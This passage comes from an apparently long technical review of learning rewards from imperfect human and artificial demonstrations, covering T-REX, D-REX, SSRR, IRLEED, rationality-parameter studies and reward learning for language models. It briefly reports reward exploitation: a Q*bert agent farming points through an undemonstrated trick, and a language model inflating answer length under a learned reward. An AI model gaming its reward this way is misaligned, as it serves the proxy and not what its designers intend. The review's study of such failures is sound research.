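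| Game | Best demonstration | Score, true ranking | Score, workers' ranking | Learned reward follows the true score (true ranking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | closely |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | closely |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | closely |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | closely |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | closely |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | weakly |
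| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | weakly |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | weakly |

With the true ranking, the new agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Each score comes from the best of three training runs, and picking that run requires knowing the true score.

Q*bert shows by far the largest improvement, but its learned reward extrapolates poorly. Brown and colleagues found that the agent had discovered it could score points repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. The score doubled with the workers' rankings, even though they ordered only 76% of the Q*bert pairs correctly. A worse ranking cannot have given the learner more information about the game, so the high scores probably reflect a lucky discovery during training.

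In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games that neither side won clearly. An agent that loses slowly scores better than one that loses quickly, so an agent trained on this reward still beat the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues may have encouraged such a reward by always taking the video clip from the better game at the same point as the clip from the worse game, or later, which favours rewards that rise as a game goes on.

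The Space Invaders results are better evidence that T-REX can learn a game's objective. Of the recorded screens that Brown and colleagues checked, the one with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed, which never happened in the demonstrations.

They also ranked recordings of novice human players by true score in five games. The new agents beat the best human demonstration in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent scored 0 and the best novice scored 2,600. Both of those games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while pursuing several objectives.

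### Adding noise instead of asking for a ranking

Later in 2019, Brown, Goo and Niekum introduced Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), which does not need to be given a ranking. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the learner first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator's actions (behavioural cloning). It then replaces a share η of the policy's actions with random ones, records trajectories at several values of η, and ranks them on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. The rest is the same as in T-REX.

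If a running robot trained to copy the demonstrator moves at 3 metres per second without noise, 2 with some noise and 1 with more, the learner can infer that faster is better and extrapolate beyond 3. The learned reward can then favour running faster than the demonstrator did.

D-REX assumes that adding noise makes a demonstrator's behaviour worse. This assumption fails if the demonstrator does worse than random movement, like a walker who steps in and out of the mud forever. Noise improves this walker's behaviour, so D-REX would rank the trajectories in the wrong order.

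A learner can infer the wrong reward even when it correctly assumes that noise makes the demonstrator perform worse. Replacing all of the short-sighted walker's moves with random ones does worsen its performance, but random movement ends at home 40% of the time, while the short-sighted walker always goes to the kiosk. A learner that ranks the noiseless walks highest will therefore infer that the kiosk is better than home. Adding noise shows which parts of the behaviour the demonstrator performs reliably, and these include its systematic errors.

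### Fitting a curve to the effect of noise

Chen and colleagues criticised D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels. Suppose three trajectories have no noise, some noise and complete noise, and their learned returns are r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed at 10 and 0, the ranking loss is smallest when r₂ is 5, whether the middle trajectory has 1% noise or 50%. The proof treats the returns as free numbers, but in practice a network calculates them from the states. A trajectory with 1% noise looks almost the same as one with none, so the network will probably not give them returns that far apart.

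Their alternative, Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), estimates how much harm each level of noise does. It starts with a rough reward and an imitating policy from adversarial IRL (AIRL). The learner adds noise to this policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits the S-shaped curve described earlier, σ(η), to the scores. It then trains a new reward network to minimise

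average of (R(trajectory) − σ(η))²,

so that each trajectory's return lies on the curve.

AIRL's reward is least reliable for behaviour unlike that of its own policy, which is where SSRR relies on it. Chen and colleagues therefore add noise to the policy during AIRL training, which exposes the reward network to a wider range of states. This variant, Noisy-AIRL, does not help with the short-sighted walker, because AIRL still rewards resemblance to the demonstrator and noise reduces that resemblance.

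Chen and colleagues tested the learned rewards on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant by correlating learned returns with true returns. They also swapped parts between the two methods to separate the effect of the trajectories from that of the loss. Each result is an average over five trials.

| Task | Cloned policy, D-REX loss | Cloned policy, SSRR loss | Noisy-AIRL, D-REX loss | Noisy-AIRL, SSRR loss |
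|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The last column averages 0.95, the figure Chen and colleagues report for their method. They report about 0.75 for earlier work, but that average uses a correlation of 0.797 for Hopper, which comes from applying D-REX's loss to trajectories from AIRL. With D-REX's own cloned policy, the average is 0.48. On Hopper, both losses failed with the cloned policy and worked well with Noisy-AIRL, so most of the improvement came from better trajectories. On Ant, Noisy-AIRL helped only when combined with the fitted curve. A competing group produced all of these D-REX results.

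For the policy test, Chen and colleagues trained new agents on the rewards with soft actor-critic.

| Task | Number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

Both methods beat the demonstrators, SSRR by a much larger margin. However, for each method, Chen and colleagues picked the reward that correlated best with the true reward out of five attempts. That choice requires knowing the true reward, so typical results may be lower.

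### A table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also taught a Sawyer robot arm to return a ball with topspin. They guided the arm through five deliberately mediocre strokes, then added nine levels of random disturbance to its joint speeds. They could not replace whole actions with random ones, the method used in the simulations, because the arm was controlled by speed.

The robot trained with SSRR returned the ball 32% faster than in the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues also report 40% more topspin. They measured spin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by 14%. That measure includes the effects of gravity and air resistance. AIRL's strokes were slower than the demonstrations, but not significantly.

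The comparison uses ten successful SSRR strokes, but the robot's success rate was 75% with SSRR and 20% with AIRL. The SSRR strokes also scored higher under the learned reward, but training maximised that reward. Because no true reward exists for a good topspin stroke, the experiment shows that the policy improved on three things the researchers cared about but cannot show how accurate the learned reward is.

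### Estimating each demonstrator's expertise

Beliaev and Pedarsani use no ranking and add no noise. Their method, Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators (IRLEED), needs to know only which demonstrations came from the same source. It assumes that demonstrator i follows a soft-optimal policy with its own rationality parameter βᵢ, and pursues a distorted version of the true reward,

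rᵢ = r + εᵢ.

The bias εᵢ represents a consistent misjudgement of what is worth doing. The learner searches for the shared reward r, the biases and the βs that together make all the demonstrations most likely.

When rewards are weighted sums of features, the learner updates its estimate of each demonstrator's bias the way MaxEnt IRL updates its weights, using the difference between observed and predicted feature counts. It updates the shared reward using the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the demonstrator's consistency βᵢ, so more consistent demonstrators have more influence. The learner raises βᵢ if the demonstrator earns more under their own distorted reward than the model predicts, and lowers it if they earn less.

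The data cannot separate βᵢ, r and εᵢ, because each demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(r + εᵢ). A shared reward of zero, with each demonstrator's whole reward treated as bias, fits as well as the truth. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is among the best fits and acknowledge that others fit equally well. Their neural network version adds a penalty on the size of the biases. Their gridworld version lets the shared reward settle before adjusting the biases, and does this only twice.

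The method can remove errors that differ between demonstrators, but an error they all share becomes part of the estimated reward. Suppose every β is 1, the true reward for reaching home is 10, and three demonstrators behave as if it were 7, 10 and 13. With a very small penalty on the squared biases, the estimated shared reward is their average, 10, which is correct. If they behave as if it were 5, 6 and 7, the estimate is 6.

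Beliaev and Pedarsani tested IRLEED in a gridworld where the demonstrators' biases were favourable to it. They generated five demonstrators at a time from the model that IRLEED assumes, with biases drawn at random around zero. Across 121 combinations of bias and randomness, IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from MaxEnt IRL. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were consistent but badly biased, which fits the theory, since such demonstrators mislead MaxEnt IRL most.

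The IRLEED paper tests the recovered reward only in a grid with three rewarding corners. The demonstrators visited one corner too often, and MaxEnt IRL overvalued it. A picture of the two recovered rewards shows that IRLEED corrected most of this error, but the paper gives no overall measure of accuracy.

The other experiments measure only how well the policies perform. They compare IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), the method it builds on. IQ learns a single function that implies both a reward and a policy. In these experiments, the bias changes the action values or the policy instead of the reward.

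With three erratic and biased demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.55 times as high as the best of them in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and 1.28 times as high in Lunar Lander. The corresponding figures for IQ were 0.97 and 0.68. When the demonstrators were good, both methods matched the best one. The demonstrators' biases were again randomly generated and added to the action values of a well-trained agent.

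Beliaev and Pedarsani got less favourable results when they combined existing recordings of skilled human players with those of a trained agent, although the human recordings had different colours and frame rates.

| Game | Average score, trained agent | Average score, human players | IQ, combined data | IRLEED, combined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 1,285 | 1,801 | 755 | 910 |
| Q*bert | 14,760 | 17,340 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

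IRLEED learned better policies from the combined data than IQ did, but they still scored well below both sources. In Hopper, IRLEED also beat IQ on a mixture of data from one good and two partly trained demonstrators, but training on the good demonstrator's data alone worked better than either method did on the mixture.

### Known levels of expertise

Researchers sometimes know roughly how skilled each demonstrator is, as with specialists and general practitioners treating the same disease. *SPRINQL* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) presents a method for this case that learns entirely from recordings, without interacting with the environment. It needs a small set of expert demonstrations and larger sets from one or more lower skill levels.

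The learner matches a weighted mixture of the levels, with the largest weight on the experts. Weighting reduces the influence of poor demonstrators but does not remove it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, a fifth of the behaviour in the mixture would still come from the lower level. The method therefore also learns a reference reward from the ranking of the levels, using the same kind of model as T-REX, and penalises differences between the final reward and this reference.

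Hoang and colleagues report that the recovered rewards correlate strongly and positively with the true ones. They present this as an advantage over other ways of learning from mixed recordings, which recover only a policy. Because the penalty pulls the final reward towards one learned from the ranking, the high correlation could come largely from the ranking.

### Rewarding what demonstrators do often

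Azad, Padar and colleagues (2025), in *SR-Reward*, take the opposite approach and add no information about quality. Their reward is higher for states and actions that lead along paths the demonstrators often take. It uses the successor representation, which is the expected discounted count of features from a given point onwards:

M(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[M(s′, a′)],

where φ is a list of features and s′ and a′ are the demonstrator's next state and action. The reward is the length of the vector M. The learner also adds noise to recorded states and actions and trains the reward to be lower for these altered copies, so that an agent does not stray into situations that nobody demonstrated.

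Azad and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes optimal demonstrations and treats good and poor ones equally. The learned reward will therefore favour whatever most demonstrators do. They tested the method on demonstrations of varying quality from four simulated robot tasks, including a mixture of expert and mediocre runs. Agents trained on the learned reward performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and the mixture caused no significant drop in performance.

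This result provides little evidence about the learned reward, because behavioural cloning, which uses no reward, performed about as well. The agents learned only from recordings, with algorithms that keep them close to the recorded behaviour, so the reward may have made little difference. Azad and colleagues did not report how closely the learned rewards matched the true ones in this test.

Another experiment, which used expert recordings, shows the same problem more clearly. In a task where a robot hand hammers a nail, one algorithm scored 117 with the learned reward and 71 with the true one. It scored higher because the learned reward was easier for it to use, not because that reward was more accurate.

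In a direct test of the learned reward, on a task where the hand moves an object, adding noise to expert trajectories sharply lowered their returns under that reward. This shows that the reward falls as behaviour moves away from the demonstrations. That is useful when the demonstrator is an expert, but with a poor demonstrator it would penalise improvements.

### Separating a shared goal from personal style

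Demonstrators can also differ because they prefer different ways of doing the same task. Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, extend SSRR to demonstrators who are both imperfect and different in style. Their method, called REPRESENT, gives each style i a reward

Rᵢ = R₀ + αᵢR̃ᵢ,

where R₀ is the shared goal, R̃ᵢ is the part specific to the style, and αᵢ sets its weight.

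The learner applies Noisy-AIRL and fits a noise curve separately for each style. It then trains all the reward networks together to match the curves. A penalty keeps the style-specific parts small, so that the shared part holds as much of the reward as possible. An opposing term makes each style's reward distinguish its own demonstrations from the others'. The researcher must label each demonstration's style in advance. As with IRLEED, a bad habit common to all the demonstrators would end up in the shared reward.

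Xue and colleagues generated two styles of behavior for each of three simulated tasks by rewarding agents for behaving distinctively as well as for doing the task, and stopped training early. They also removed the rules that end an episode when a robot falls, so that Hopper could crawl. The shared reward correlated with the true reward at 0.949 on Hopper, 0.929 on HalfCheetah and 0.999 on a pendulum-balancing task.

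SSRR performed much worse when the styles were mixed. On Hopper, its correlation was 0.933 and 0.916 when it learned from each style separately, but 0.578 when it learned from both together. More demonstrations made the reward worse because the method treated differences in style as differences in quality.

Xue and colleagues also trained new agents on the rewards, and their results show how poorly correlation predicts performance.

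| Task | Reward | Correlation with true reward | Average return of demonstrations | Return of new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | SSRR, first style | 0.913 | 1,243 | −256 |
| HalfCheetah | D-REX, both styles | 0.779 | 1,208 | 3,149 |
| HalfCheetah | REPRESENT, shared | 0.929 | 1,208 | 3,540 |
| Hopper | REPRESENT, shared | 0.949 | 1,393 | 1,692 |
| Hopper | REPRESENT, second style | 0.957 | 1,588 | 2,893 |
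| Pendulum | SSRR, first style | 0.434 | 862 | 9,290 |

A reward with a correlation of 0.913 produced an agent that did far worse than the demonstrations, while one with a correlation of 0.779 produced an agent that did much better. The first agent may have found behaviour that was absent from the test trajectories and was wrongly given a high reward, as with the misleading Mirage reward described earlier. The second result, from the pendulum task, is easier to explain because the correlation varied greatly between the five attempts, so some of the rewards were probably good.

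In Xue and colleagues' comparison on Hopper, removing the penalty on style raised the return from the shared reward from 1,692 to 1,785 but lowered the returns for the two separate styles.

In a simulated kitchen, the experimenters used a keyboard to steer a robot arm that moved a kettle, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The reward at each step was the negative of the distance between the kettle and its goal. Demonstrations in the two styles returned −123 and −174. Agents trained on the reward learned for each style did only slightly better, at −122 and −169, while an agent trained on the reward shared by both styles reached −106. Cloned policies for the two styles returned −468 and −529.

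## Evidence from human demonstrators

Most of the evidence so far comes from demonstrations by programs whose errors the researchers designed. It applies to people only if human errors have similar effects, which is hard to test when the true reward is unknown.

### Scoring a reward when the true one is unknown

The most direct way to test reward learning on human demonstrators is to give them a reward to pursue. The researcher tells participants what each outcome is worth, records what they do and checks whether a learning algorithm can recover those values. The demonstrations then contain real human errors, and the researcher knows the correct reward. But the test depends on participants adopting the assigned reward, and someone who is bored or prefers a tidy route is partly pursuing something else.

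Another solution is to use the points that a game or simulated task already awards, as Brown and colleagues did with recordings of novice Atari players. However, players may not care only about points. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) describes such a mismatch in recordings of people opening a door with a simulated robot hand. The task's reward is highest when the door is fully open, but people sometimes stopped slightly earlier. A learner that recovered exactly what those people wanted would score lower as a result.

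Researchers can also ask people to judge pairs of results and check whether the recovered reward ranks each pair the same way. This tests the reward without training a policy, but only on the pairs people judged. Predicting people's future behaviour, as Ziebart and colleagues did with taxi drivers, is weaker evidence because a wrong reward combined with a wrong model of the demonstrator can predict that behaviour just as well.

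### Fitting beta to each kind of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner should estimate β separately for each kind of feedback instead of fixing it at 1. The same person may have a lower β for demonstrations than for comparisons, because steering through a maze can be harder than judging which of two routes is better. The researchers assigned reward functions first to simulated people and then to real ones.

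The simulations used ten-by-ten grids with tiles in four colours and a goal in the bottom-right corner. The learner had to infer a value for each colour. All the candidate rewards had the same overall size, so the learner could separate β from the scale of the reward. There were only 1,000 candidates, so it could calculate their probabilities exactly. A simulated person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or choose where the robot should stop on a planned route.

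The learner first estimated β from calibration data, which consisted of five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards. It then received five pieces of feedback for an unknown reward. Ghosal and colleagues planned a route with the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and measured

regret = 1 − (return from the inferred reward − return from random moves) / (return from the true reward − return from random moves).

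All three returns are calculated with the true reward. For example, if planning with the true reward earns 10, random movement earns 2 and planning with the inferred reward earns 8, the regret is 0.25.

The estimates of β were accurate to within about 0.06 on average. When feedback was very noisy, the learner with a fitted β had much lower regret than the one with β fixed at 1, and did about as well as a learner given the true β.

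### Why overestimating beta does more harm

The simulations also showed an asymmetry. Assuming too high a β raised regret considerably, while assuming too low a β had little effect.

For example, suppose a person chooses ten times between a red tile and a blue one. Red is worth 3 more, but the person picks it only eight times, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. The learner initially gives equal probability to the true reward and to a false one under which blue is worth 0.5 more.

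| Assumed β | Probability the learner gives to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.46 | 94% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 0.01% |

If the learner assumes β = 5, it treats a mistake that loses 3 units of reward as almost impossible, so two such mistakes outweigh eight correct choices. Under the false reward, those eight choices are mistakes, but each loses little reward. If the learner assumes β = 0.1, it still favours the true reward but is less certain than it should be.

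Ghosal and colleagues prove the general point behind this. If a person makes a choice that is worse than the best one by some amount, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most

exp(−β × amount),

which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. They also show that a higher β concentrates the learner's belief on fewer rewards, so it becomes more confident whether or not it is right.

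Their argument that a low β is safe even when the person never errs is less sound. They claim that the true reward then fits the choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes, but their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose a perfect chooser takes red, which is worth 0.5 more than blue. If the learner assumes β = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 62%, while a false reward that makes red worth 2 more gives it 88%, so the false reward fits better. The false reward still ranks the two colours correctly, which may be why the error rarely affected planning in the simulations.

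Underestimating β can still distort the inferred reward. In a longer version of *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), the squared error in the inferred colour values rose when the learner underestimated β, but regret did not. The advice to err on the low side therefore suits a learner that only has to plan a route.

### Fitting beta to people with systematic errors

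Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with three of the biases that Chan and colleagues had defined: short-sightedness, attention only to the peak of an experience, and optimism or pessimism. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two but not for the third. With short-sightedness and attention to peaks combined, regret was 0.37 at β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a learner that knew the biases exactly. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

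Fitting β helps by making the learner give less weight to biased demonstrations, though it cannot correct the bias. Consistent with this, assuming β = 0.5 for short-sighted demonstrators closed much of the gap with fitting β, while assuming β = 5 widened it.

A good statistical fit did not guarantee a good reward either. With a discount factor of 0.1, the Boltzmann model could reproduce the short-sighted behaviour almost perfectly with nearly any of the candidate rewards. The learner whose model included the short-sightedness did better on the same data.

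### When comparisons are more informative than demonstrations

Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations reveal more than comparisons only when β is high. At a low β, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration, even though a person chooses from every possible action in a demonstration and from only two in a comparison. This was true even when the person had the same β for both.

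They explain the reversal with an artificial problem, which can be simplified as follows. One of four colours is worth 1, its opposite is worth −1, and the other two are worth 0, as are 16 grey tiles. A demonstration is a free choice from a set containing one tile of each colour and all the grey tiles, while a comparison is a choice between two opposite colours. Identifying the good colour with certainty takes 2 bits of information.

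| β | Average information from one demonstration | Average information from one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 0.50 bits |

An erratic person usually picks a grey tile, which provides no information, but the comparison excludes grey tiles. A reliable person goes straight to the good colour, whereas half of all comparisons would be between two colours worth 0.

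A robot that overestimates how reliably people demonstrate keeps requesting demonstrations when it would do better to ask for comparisons. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons, and using the right values to choose the questions made a large difference. When the learner instead assumed β = 10 for everything and demonstrations were the most reliable feedback, using the right values to interpret the answers mattered more.

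### The test with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed the value of each colour, and reaching the goal earned another 250 points.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. Participants steered with the arrow keys while the game ran at six steps per second, so a full route of 25 steps took about four seconds. If they pressed nothing, the marker kept moving in its last direction. When comparing routes, participants had unlimited time and could see how long each route stayed on each colour.

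The learner inferred each reward using a β fitted to the same person's feedback on the other four rewards, which gave 35 trials. Compared with assuming β = 1, fitting β significantly improved reward inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not from comparisons (p = 0.34), where people were already close to optimal. The improvement was clearest when the learner could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

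The study scored real human errors against a known reward, which is rare. However, the statistical test treated the 35 trials as independent although each person contributed five, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Participants also received the same pay whatever their score. The researchers had no exact model of the participants to use as a benchmark, so the study shows that a fitted β performed better than β = 1 for these people, but not how much error their systematic mistakes still caused.

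Calibration is also harder outside a laboratory. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes a researcher can get someone to adopt a known reward function. A β fitted to a fast keyboard game may be wrong for the same person doing a slower task.

### Do artificial demonstrations predict results with human ones?

Orsini and colleagues addressed this question on a much larger scale, but for imitation rather than reward recovery. They trained over 500,000 agents, varying more than 50 design choices in adversarial imitation learning methods. These methods, which include AIRL, train a network called a discriminator to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's.

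Orsini and colleagues used demonstrations from trained agents for eight of their ten tasks. For the other two, they used recordings of people controlling a simulated hand to open a door or hammer a nail, and they also had artificial demonstrations of both tasks. They scored each learning agent by its average return during training under the task's own reward.

The best design depended on who had given the demonstrations. If D is the discriminator's probability that an action came from the demonstrator, AIRL's reward,

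log D − log(1 − D),

worked best with artificial demonstrations, while −log(1 − D) worked best with human ones. The two differ most when the agent does something that the demonstrator would almost never do. At D = 0.001, AIRL's reward is −6.9 and the other is close to 0. At D = 0.999, both are about 6.9.

A mild response to unfamiliar behaviour may help because the agents could not copy these people exactly. People chose when to end a recording, whereas the agents always had to continue for 200 steps, so an agent might need to make the same movement at a different speed. Orsini and colleagues suggest that this mismatch also explains why hiding the demonstrator's actions from the discriminator improved results with human data but generally worsened them with artificial data. Human data also required smaller discriminators and stronger measures against overfitting.

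The study concludes that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that an algorithm chosen on artificial data may perform poorly on human data. This conclusion rests on only two tasks with the same simulated hand, and some of the differences come from how the recordings were made rather than from human error. The study also measured policies rather than rewards, and the AIRL results in PointMaze showed that a policy can imitate well even when the learned reward is poor. The findings give reason to doubt that results about reward recovery carry over to human demonstrators, but the study did not test this.

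### How human errors differ from the usual recipes

Human errors often come in runs. In Ghosal and colleagues' game, a single missed key press could send the marker several tiles in the wrong direction, and a learner would count each tile as a separate choice. Fitting β accounts for how many recorded moves are wrong, but not for several of them coming from one lapse.

Pauses have a similar effect. Orsini and colleagues note that people sometimes pause to think about what to do next. Suppose a walker in the nine-square grid stands still for ten steps before every walk and then goes right. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 counts ten choices to stay for every choice to leave, and infers that staying is better by log 10, or about 2.3. More walks like this would only make the learner more certain of this wrong estimate. It could avoid the error if the data showed when the walker was thinking, but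 the recorded position does not show this, and the standard model assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the choice.

The interface also affects errors. The same seven people made many mistakes with the arrow keys but few when comparing routes. The wording of a question can matter too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which people compared pairs of routes under a known reward. The route with the higher total reward was favoured in 54.8% of answers to the ordinary question and 65.2% of answers to a question designed to encourage that criterion. A learner that used one model of human choice for both sets of answers would estimate the same reward differently from each.

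People can also improve with practice, whereas most artificial demonstrators follow a fixed policy. Ghosal and colleagues let participants practise as much as they liked before recording anything, which reduces this problem but prevents the study from showing how errors change as people learn. If someone does improve during a recording, a single β will be too high for the early demonstrations and too low for the later ones. The mismatch in the early demonstrations matters more, because overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it.

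Finally, people differ from one another. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to each participant separately, but Hong and colleagues fitted a single imitation policy to data from ten Lunar Lander players, which hides differences between them. If one player crashes from impatience and another from misjudging gravity, a policy fitted to both won't accurately describe either player.

### Rewards learned from example answers

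Developers often train language models on example answers, which demonstrate how to respond to a prompt. Here, the state is the text so far, and each action adds the next piece. Several recent methods try to recover a reward from such answers, and some test that reward directly.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) alternate between training a reward network and training a language model with that reward. In each round, the reward network learns to score the example answers above the model's own, using the same comparison formula as T-REX. The method needs no human rankings because it assumes every example is better than the model's attempt.

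In their first experiment, the researchers learned a reward from 10,000 summaries and tested it against people's held-out choices between pairs of summaries. Agreement with those choices rose over successive rounds. However, the training summaries came from a larger language model that others had trained with human preferences, so people served as judges but not as demonstrators.

A second experiment used example conversations from the UltraChat data set and tested the reward on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward gives the better of two answers the higher score. Guessing would give 50%.

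| Category | Starting model | Learned reward, round 1 | Learned reward, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 37.3% | 83.4% | 79.6% |
| Difficult chat | 50.1% | 58.6% | 62.7% |
| Safety | 62.2% | 50.2% | 48.9% |
| Reasoning | 74.1% | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Average | 55.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% |

The safety score fell to about the level of guessing, which the average does not show. The conversations may have contained few examples of when to refuse a request. The learner would then have had little evidence about what the writers would have wanted in those cases, just as it has little evidence about a pit that no recorded walk goes near.

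Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, use a much simpler reward, based on eight properties of an answer, including its length, topic and rated helpfulness. Although the title refers to imitating humans, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in their main experiments, which they acknowledge as a limitation. They learned separate rewards from two sets of demonstrations, one for adults and one for children.

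These rewards were much more useful for recognising the demonstrator than for judging quality. A demonstration scored higher than an answer from another model in 83% of comparisons for adults and 91% for children. But when Wiliński and colleagues picked the highest-scoring of 16 answers by the same model, a language model judge preferred that answer to a randomly chosen one in only 58% of the cases where it had a consistent preference. The researchers suggest the 16 answers may have been too similar for selection to help much.

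A fixed version of the reward favoured long answers. Training a model on it increased the model's average answer length from 574 to 1,480 tokens (pieces of text), while the demonstrations averaged 532. The reward then scored the model's answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of comparisons. Updating the reward during training kept the average near 648 tokens and raised the model's win rate against the original model from 58% to 86%. The updates corrected the reward by comparing each new batch of answers with the demonstrations, so they would also lead the model to repeat any mistake that the demonstrator made consistently.
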